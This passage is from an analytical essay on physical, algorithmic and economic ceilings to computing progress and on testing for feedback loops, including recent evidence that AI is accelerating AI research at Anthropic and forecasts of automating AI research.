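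If operations per joule keep growing 34 percent a year, as they have in leading AI supercomputers, a 207-fold gain would take 18 years from 2023, with a range of 13 to 24 years. Conventional chips would reach their ceiling around 2041. This limit applies only to conventional chips, as the study leaves out reversible circuits, analog computing, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, and chips that compute inside their memory.

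Transistors already seem to be improving more slowly than that. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a manufacturing process with nearly twice the density of its 2021 process and up to 70 percent better energy efficiency. Over five years, this is about 15 percent a year for density and 11 percent for efficiency. One company's laboratory results needn't match the industry's pace, but they suggest that most of the 34 percent comes from the design of chips and systems, where the limit is harder to estimate. IBM calls the process "sub-1 nanometer", but such names don't measure the spacing of transistors. On a "3-nanometer" process, the gates that switch the transistors are 48 nanometers apart.

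### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so it doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything. Landauer considered such a machine but gave up on it, because it would have to keep a record of every step and would soon run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem with a machine that runs a calculation forward, saves the answer, and then runs the calculation backward to undo the intermediate records without erasing them. This takes twice as long, but Quanta Magazine reports that in 1989 Bennett found a much faster version that needs slightly more memory.

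Reversible logic saves little energy unless the circuits also recover the energy stored in their wires and transistors, which requires changing voltages slowly. Hannah Earley worked out this relation between heat and speed and co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing. She told FirstPrinciples in an interview that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for half the power.

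Running reversible chips more slowly saves energy but requires more chips to do the same work. In 2023 an H100 cost about \$30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about \$3,000. Suppose a reversible chip had the same price and power use and followed Earley's rule. Replacing one chip with two at half speed would save \$1,500 in electricity but add \$30,000 in hardware. If the chip cost \$300 instead, the cheapest choice would be about three chips at a third of the speed, lowering the total cost from \$3,300 to about \$1,900. So reversible computing becomes attractive only once hardware is cheap compared with the electricity it uses.

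The technology is also at an early stage. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is 0.15 orders of magnitude, or one year of progress on Hanson's hardware trend.

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a speed limit. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that a physical system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy needs at least

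$$t = \frac{h}{4E}$$

to change into a fully distinguishable state, where $h$ is Planck's constant, $6.6 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. Over a long series of different states, the minimum time per step is twice as long, which allows about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps a second for each joule. This joule is energy that the computer contains, and the computer doesn't have to use it up. If each operation were a single step, a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would need only $3 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. The limit is therefore too far away to affect any current forecast.

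### Estimates of the remaining room

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collected estimates for both hardware and software in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note from the research group Forethought. For current chip technology, they use the 200-fold estimate (about 2 orders of magnitude) from Epoch AI's study by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu.

Their estimate for chips near Landauer's limit takes three steps:

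1. A joule can erase about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits.
2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. With a little extra for intermediate results, they round this to 10, which gives $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule.
3. Today's chips manage about $10^{13}$, so about 6.5 orders of magnitude remain. They summarize this as about 6.

The last two steps are open to dispute. Sharma puts the efficiency of AI chips in 2026 at $10^{12}$ operations per joule, because peak figures leave out the energy that real work uses for moving data, cooling and idle time. Starting from that figure would add an order of magnitude to the room for improvement.

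Ten erasures per operation is optimistic, however. If the minimum of 30 switches for a 4-bit operation grows with the square of the precision, an 8-bit operation needs about 120. If each switch also uses 10 to 100 times the energy of Landauer's limit for reliability, the room for improvement shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 3.5 and 4.5, before counting the wires. I would therefore treat 6 orders of magnitude as an upper bound for ordinary irreversible circuits, rather than a likely outcome.

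*Photons = Tokens* gives a far larger gap, 19 to 20 orders of magnitude for AI hardware. It counts the energy for each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at one step. A token takes about $10^{12}$ operations, which consume about a joule at the efficiency Sharma uses, and a joule could erase $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits. The gap is this large only if an ideal machine could produce a token by erasing a handful of bits. That would require an almost perfect algorithm as well as almost perfect hardware, so the figure combines possible gains from both.

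Sharma takes the human brain to perform $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second on 20 watts, which makes it 50 to 5,000 times more efficient than AI chips doing real work. The brain is evidence that at least this level of efficiency is possible, whereas Landauer's limit sets a maximum for irreversible machines. The comparison with chips is only a rough guide, because the hundredfold range comes from disagreement about what counts as an operation in a brain.

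For software, Davidson and his co-authors also start from the brain. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations, and they assume that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would take $10^{29}$. If a computation in the model is as useful as one in a brain, training could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. They add 4 to 12 orders because people spend little of their lives on focused study, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolution shaped under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

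This estimate is much weaker than the hardware estimates. The first 5 orders of magnitude depend on a forecast about one model, and the rest is judgment. No theorem limits the improvement in training to 17 orders of magnitude or establishes that 9 are possible.

| Estimate | Orders of magnitude left | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.0) | Conventional irreversible chips |
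| Davidson and colleagues, current technology | About 2 | Same as above |
| Davidson and colleagues, near Landauer's limit | About 6 | 10 erased bits per 8-bit operation |
| *Photons = Tokens*, per gate | 3 to 6 | One erased bit per switch |
| *Photons = Tokens*, per token | 19 to 20 | Nearly perfect algorithms too |
| Davidson and colleagues, software | About 13 (9 to 17) | Comparison with human learning |

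Davidson and colleagues also count about 5 orders of magnitude from making more chips with energy captured on Earth, and about 9 more from capturing all of the sun's output. These gains would raise total capacity, but they don't belong in a model of design quality.

### Price can fall after performance stalls

Operations per dollar can keep rising after operations per joule level off. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, makes this argument for AI chips. Larger factories and better manufacturing can make the same chip cheaper, and competition can reduce the seller's profit.

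Commenters on the post disagree about how much this could achieve. One cites a report that Nvidia's margin was 80 to 90 percent of the sale price, so selling at cost would improve performance per dollar 5- to 10-fold. Another replies with company accounts showing that Nvidia had revenue of \$61 billion and direct costs of \$17 billion in the year to January 2024, so selling at direct cost would have improved performance per dollar 3.6-fold. Its competitor AMD earned an operating profit of only \$0.4 billion on \$23 billion of revenue, so giving up that profit would have let it cut prices very little. AMD also spent \$6 billion on research, which it could stop if there were nothing left to find. Giving up both the profit and the research would have let it cut prices by 28 percent.

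Gains of this kind come only once, and the cost of electricity limits their size. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost \$30,000 and five years of power for it cost \$3,000, so making the hardware free would reduce the total cost 11-fold. If chips also became 207 times more efficient, the total cost of a computation could fall about 2,300-fold, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. The limit on cost reduction is therefore about one order of magnitude higher than the limit on efficiency gains for conventional chips, unless electricity also gets cheaper.

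From a curve that begins in 1900, the post estimated that performance per dollar was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023 and would double faster in later years. That implied at least a nearly 8-fold rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data on AI chips bought over that period show a 2.5-fold rise. The data reflect average purchases rather than the best value on the market, but they show no sign that falling prices are making growth accelerate.

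### Limits on algorithms

Mathematical limits can be firmer than physical ones because a proof doesn't depend on what engineers can build. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps.

Sorting is a standard example. A list of $n$ different items can start in any of $n!$ orders, where $n!$ is $1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$, and a sorting algorithm has to determine which. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. The algorithm therefore needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons, or 8,530 for a thousand items. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than 8,977. Better computers and more researchers could have reduced that number by at most 5 percent since then.

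Other problems have reached their limits too. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list of a million with at most 20 comparisons, and no comparison-based method can guarantee fewer. Algorithms for the largest-sum problem reached the minimum of about $n$ steps in 1982. A distributional model that assigns a Pareto tail to such a problem will predict impossible improvements.

Lower bounds have assumptions of their own:

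- They apply only to the operations that the proof allows. A program that sorts whole numbers by their digits doesn't compare items, so it can take fewer steps than the bound on comparisons.
- They usually ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes $50\,n \log_2 n$ steps has the best possible growth rate for sorting by comparison, but it could still become many times faster.
- They usually cover only exact answers in the worst case, the same restriction as in Sherry and Thompson's survey.

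For many important problems, nobody knows how much faster algorithms can get. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least about $n^2$ steps, because the program has to read every number. The textbook method takes $n^3$, and by 2024 the best known method took about $n^{2.37}$. For matrices with a million rows, future methods might therefore reduce the number of steps by up to another factor of 170, ignoring overhead, or might not reduce it at all.

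The uncertainty is far greater for Boolean satisfiability. With 100 true-or-false variables there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations to try. For formulas of unrestricted form, no known method does much better than trying them all in the worst case. But nobody has ruled out a method whose steps grow only as a power of the number of variables. If they grew as the cube, 100 variables would take about a million steps, so the possible improvement ranges from almost nothing to 24 orders of magnitude. Most experts expect it to be near the low end, but a modeler who needs a ceiling for this problem has to choose one without a proof.

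Similarly, a program that trains a language model has to read its training text at least once, but this bound is so low that we can infer almost nothing from it about how much compute the best possible method would need.

### What a ceiling does to the trend

Suppose that quality can still improve by 6 orders of magnitude before it reaches its ceiling, and that it is now growing by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the pace of Hanson's hardware trend. Two simple assumptions about how it approaches the ceiling give very different futures.

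In the first case, researchers keep finding improvements of equal size until none are left. The gain after $t$ years is $0.15\,t$, and growth continues at this constant rate for 40 years, then stops. The invented design with 100 yes-or-no choices behaved this way when the laboratory tried each choice once.

In the second, the speed falls in proportion to the remaining room. If $x$ is the number of orders gained so far,

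$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.025\,(6 - x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 6\left(1 - e^{-0.025t}\right).$$

The constant is 0.025 because $0.025 \times 6$ gives the starting speed of 0.15. This curve slows from the first day and never quite reaches the ceiling.

| Years from now | Gain with constant steps | Gain if speed follows remaining room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 orders | 1.3 orders |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
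| 40 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

After ten years the two curves differ by 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, which is too little to notice in real data. If yearly shocks are as large as those Farmer and Lafond measured for transistor costs, random variation over ten years has a standard deviation of about 0.33 orders of magnitude, twice the gap. Even a forecaster who knew the starting speed exactly would have to wait about 27 years for the gap to reach two standard deviations.

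So a straight line in the past is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. The same is true in a model where designs are drawn from a Pareto tail with $\alpha = 1$, cut off 6 orders of magnitude above the present best, and the number of draws grows exponentially. When the best design would have gained 5 orders of magnitude without the cutoff, it has still gained 4.96 with it. The slowdown becomes obvious only in the last order of magnitude.

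It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from a visible slowdown. A former chip designer, commenting on the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, calculated how long each hundredfold gain in performance per dollar had taken. The first, starting in 1997, took 6 years, the second took 9, and the third took 11. If the rate of progress falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, the first two intervals put the ceiling about 1 order of magnitude above the 2023 level, while the last two put it about 8 orders above. The same data could therefore be used to argue that progress is nearly over or that most of it is still to come.

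An independent estimate of the ceiling, such as the one for conventional chips, is therefore more useful than another decade of trend data. But it limits only the final level of performance, not how quickly progress reaches it. With 6 orders of magnitude left, progress at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would reach the ceiling in 12 years, while progress at 0.05 would take 120. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

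The overall trend may also continue after individual sources of improvement reach their limits, as it did when clock speeds leveled off. A modeler should therefore set a separate limit for each source where the data allow it, and test how the forecast changes if each limit is ten times higher or lower.

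## Test whether feedback was present

A straight line on a log plot is consistent with some explanations that involve feedback and some that don't. An equation from growth economics covers both kinds, and working through it shows which observations could distinguish them.

### The growth equation

Economists who study growth often use the equation that Bloom and colleagues fitted to chips:

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = a\,E\,Q^{-\beta}.$$

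Here $a$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. To add feedback in the strict sense, suppose that research gets $\kappa$ percent faster when the engineers' computers get one percent better. If engineers always use the latest computers, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = a\,E\,Q^{\kappa-\beta}.$$

Only the difference between $\kappa$ and $\beta$ affects the curve. If effort grows at a constant rate $n$ and quality at a constant rate $g$, then $\beta - \kappa = n/g$. For chips, $n$ is 6.7 percent and $g$ is 35 percent, so the difference is 0.19. Bloom and colleagues treat this difference as $\beta$, which is correct if $\kappa$ is zero. But a $\beta$ of 0.69 with a $\kappa$ of 0.5 would fit their data equally well.

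The table gives four explanations that all produce growth of 35 percent a year. The $\kappa$ of 0.5 is invented. The last two columns show the growth rate 20 years after a freeze on the engineers' computers and 20 years after a freeze on research effort.

| Explanation | Growth in effort | $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Computers frozen | Effort frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effort, constant returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 35% |
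| Rising effort, falling returns | 6.7% | 0.19 | 0 | 35% | 15% |
| Steady effort, falling returns, feedback | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 35% |
| Rising effort, steeper falling returns, feedback | 6.7% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 12% | 15% |

The 18-fold rise in research effort on chips rules out the two explanations in which effort is steady. The other two predict the same effort, the same quality curve, and the same result from a funding freeze. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the engineers' computers changed and nothing else did.

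### Four tests and how they can mislead

**Measuring effort separately.** Steady effort is enough for exponential growth if returns are constant, but effort has to keep rising if returns fall. This test can mislead when companies aim for a particular pace. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations for Moore's law. Effort would then rise because research got harder, and feedback would show up only as slower growth in spending. The knife-edge problem would also disappear, because managers would be keeping the growth rate steady.

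One test is to change the computers that engineers use. Without feedback, slower computers would not slow progress. With a $\kappa$ of 0.5, halving the quality of their computers would cut the rate of progress by 29 percent. The closest thing to a natural experiment began around 2004, when processors stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked in 2008 whether this would slow Moore's law over the next five to ten years. A former Intel employee replied that the effect on progress was indirect and therefore hard to predict with confidence, and that programmers could by then get nearly proportional speedups from dozens of processors working together, at least for some kinds of computation.

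Progress didn't collapse. The peak speed of AI chips has grown about 36 percent a year, compared with 40 percent for transistors per Intel processor before 2000. But these are different measures, and engineers could replace much of the lost speed by using more processors. This kind of test also misses indirect effects. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that Intel's chips help people all over the world write software and design equipment that Intel later uses. Those people would still have new computers if only Intel's engineers were given old ones.

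One way to test for feedback is to compare fields. If feedback is strong, a technology should improve faster when its makers use it in their research. Particle accelerators are a counterexample, since by Vepstas's figures their energy doubled about as often as transistor counts did. But accelerator designers use computers too, so we can't use accelerators to learn what would have happened without better computers.

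A comparison within chipmaking may work better. Circuit design happens mostly on computers, while making smaller features also takes many physical experiments. If feedback is strong, design should contribute a growing share of progress. IBM's 2026 process fits this, since it improves energy efficiency by only about 11 percent a year while whole AI systems have improved by 34 percent. But transistors approaching their physical limits would produce the same pattern.

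**Size and timing of gains.** A lucky jump in quality makes the next improvement harder to find. With feedback, it also helps engineers find improvements faster, but only once they have computers with the new chips. In the table's last explanation, a 10 percent jump would lower growth from 35 percent a year to 33, and the new computers would then raise it to 34. Yearly shocks to transistor costs have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, which would hide these changes.

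With feedback, each dollar of research should also produce more records, because better computers let engineers try more designs. Intel's processors set far more records than the growth in research effort would produce if engineers searched a single pool of designs. However, the extra records can also be explained without feedback if engineers searched for improvements to several parts separately.

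### Design software and the case for a small effect

Yudkowsky's guess that a ten-year change in computers would alter the doubling time by about a month implies a $\kappa$ of about 0.012. He reasoned that Intel spends far more on salaries and factories than on computers. If it had only old machines, he argued, it would link many of them, and the extra cost would still be a small part of its income. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, since a company that manages this can gain speed just by shrinking its old design.

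But $\kappa$ can't be this small over longer periods. If it were, engineers in 2014 would have been only 16 percent slower with the computers of 1971, which were about 3 million times worse. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that Intel's largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors, and that engineering on this scale requires computer assistance.

The former Intel employee, who had spent two years in process engineering, believed that progress was nearly proportional to computing power. A chip can run no faster than its slowest chain of circuits. Engineers use physical simulations to find these chains and check their fixes, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Shrinking a design changes which chains are slowest in ways that are hard to predict, so they have to simulate it again each time. Linking old machines together wouldn't have solved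 the problem, because few people could write simulation software that ran well on many processors and was still easy to change.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known Intel relied so heavily on physical simulation, and asked for an estimate. The former employee guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster. With computers from ten years in the past, Intel would have had to leave larger safety margins, release new designs much less often, and switch to multiple processors per chip sooner.

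The two are closer than this suggests. In making the estimate, the former employee chose the cautious assumption that better computers wouldn't speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which determines the number of transistors on a chip. Under that assumption, faster computers would have led to better designs without speeding up Moore's law in its original sense. A modeler who measures transistor counts should therefore expect less feedback than one who measures operations per second.

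The former employee also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. This fits the last row of the table, where better tools mostly offset growing difficulty. In that case, engineers would depend heavily on computers even though progress never accelerated. The evidence is only one insider's recollection and one outsider's guess. It doesn't give a value for $\kappa$, but it makes $\kappa = 0$ very unlikely.

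### Yudkowsky and Hanson on past self-improvement

Yudkowsky accepts that computers help people design computers, but he argues that this loop was too weak to explain Moore's law. He compares it to a single bond that pays \$500, bought by someone who earns \$100,000 a year. The bond adds to their income, but that income won't grow exponentially unless they keep reinvesting a large share of it. Similarly, a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can speed itself up once by optimizing its own code, but repeating the process doesn't make it any faster.

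Yudkowsky contrasts this with an economy whose researchers are software running on the chips they design. If human researchers double computer speed every 18 months, the software researchers would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next, and 4.5 for the one after. Speed would become infinite after 36 months if physics allowed it. He says this scenario isn't realistic and uses it only to show how strong feedback changes a growth curve.

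Hanson replied that growth often involves loops in which each factor encourages the next, and that many of these loops don't accelerate. He therefore considered it an open question whether AI would create an accelerating one. He also objected that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. On his account, neither a loop in past computing nor another one involving AI would be remarkable.

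This reflected a disagreement about method. In posts that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes, Hanson prefers concepts that have already proved useful in familiar cases. He compares a future transition with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. He still forecast fast growth, expecting the next transition to reduce the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

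Yudkowsky instead appeals to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that an observed regularity can break down when the behavior behind it changes. He argues that Moore's law depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up. To prevent acceleration, chips would have to get harder to improve so quickly that human engineers could never have achieved exponential growth.

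The growth equation shows when this argument works. If the researchers run on their own chips, the work they do each year is proportional to $Q$. Their tools no longer seem to get faster, because the researchers speed up by the same factor. So 1 replaces $\kappa$, and growth with a fixed number of researchers accelerates if $\beta$ is below 1.

- If past feedback was negligible, $\beta$ is 0.19 and each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. A $\beta$ of 1 would have limited past growth to about 7 percent a year, so Yudkowsky is right that history rules it out.
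- If $\kappa$ was 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.69 and each doubling takes 81 percent as long.
- If $\kappa$ was 0.81, $\beta$ is 1 and the doublings don't speed up at all, even though chips still improved 35 percent a year in the past.

His forecast therefore depends on his guess about the computers Intel engineers used. The more that better tools contributed to past growth, the harder the underlying problem must be, and the less researchers gain by running on their own chips.

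The same issue affects forecasts about AI research assistants, which fall far short of that scenario. If they are only the latest kind of design software, they may be what keeps $\kappa$ at its old value, and the trend continues. If they add a new loop on top of the old one, raising $\kappa$ by just 0.1 would eventually increase growth in chip quality from 35 percent a year to 73 percent. Raising it by 0.19 would make growth keep accelerating until something else, such as a physical ceiling, limited it.

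### Returns to software research

Nobody has separated $\kappa$ from $\beta$ for software either, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates their combined effect. It defines $r$ as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the growth equation without feedback, $r = 1/\beta$.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is below 1, each takes more than twice as much, so progress slows down even though there are more researchers. In one of Forethought's examples, each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, and the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. In another,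 each takes 1.5 times as much work, so the first two doublings take 2 and 1.5 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 8 months.

| Field | Estimated $r$ | Work for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | 1.5 |
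| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 | 1.15 |
| Computer hardware, longer history | About 7 | 1.1 |

The figure for AI chips agrees with the chip data from Bloom and colleagues, since $1/0.19$ is 5.3. Most of the software estimates come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

Most values are above 1, but they are calculated as if researchers produced all the progress, when the computers available for experiments were also improving. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and they would lose that source of progress if hardware stopped growing. Allowing for this and for gains that the efficiency data miss, Forethought lowers its best guess for $r$ from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. For language models, holding compute fixed removed half the measured progress on a log scale.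 If the same were true of image recognition, its $r$ would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the feedback loop would die out.

Even a feedback loop that slows over time can produce fast progress at first. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### A simple model of automated research

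METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from a group that evaluates AI systems, puts AI assistance directly into the growth equation:

$$\frac{d \ln S}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta}.$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ give the returns to labor and compute. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so automating half of the tasks doubles effective labor. The share $f$ rises along an S-curve as software improves and compute grows, which creates the feedback.

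If AI goes from doing half of the tasks to three quarters, effective labor doubles again, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the rate of progress rises by only 15 percent. With a $\beta$ of 0.65, the middle of METR's range, the extra difficulty cancels that gain once software has improved by 24 percent. Software improves that much in about seven weeks at the model's starting pace of 5-fold a year. AI therefore has to keep taking over tasks, or compute and the workforce have to keep growing, for progress to stay fast.

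In METR's simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but more slowly than exponentially. The median run still reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. The result depends most on $\beta$ and on how much better AI must get to take over more tasks.

This forecast assumes feedback, so it can't serve as evidence that feedback exists. Its parameters are mostly educated guesses. METR doubts that anyone can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

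### Anthropic's pace in 2026

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

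This comes close to the tests above. METR measured other inputs separately, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The tools also changed a great deal in a short time. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

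The estimate still varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders also can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

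If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Overall capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Software research needs both labor and compute for experiments. If each matters equally, labor has to speed up by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
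3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping it up takes more help each month. This raises the speedup needed today to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times, a surprisingly close match, but self-reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

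In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base a forecast on METR's estimate. They take AI's contribution to be a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November 2026. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027 and outperform the best human team.

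Part of this forecast doesn't need the loop to get stronger, since extending the recent pace gives a date in the second half of 2027. Keeping only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration moves the median to February 2027. Adding an estimate that AI's contribution was 1.2-fold in May makes the median later again. These dates follow from METR's estimate and don't provide independent support for it.

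Falling returns allow a further test. Suppose AI doubled research output once and then stopped getting more helpful. With a $\beta$ of 0.65 and a normal pace of 5-fold a year, software would at first improve twice as fast as normal, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The average over the year would be about 1.5 times normal, at the bottom of METR's interval for capabilities as a whole. A larger one-time boost could raise that average to 2, but progress would still be fastest at the beginning. If AI keeps becoming more helpful, the pace should instead hold steady or rise. Cotra takes METR's findings to mean that Anthropic's models are still improving at the faster rate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Both are evidence that the loop is still strengthening,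 but a public month-by-month record of the pace would be a much better test.
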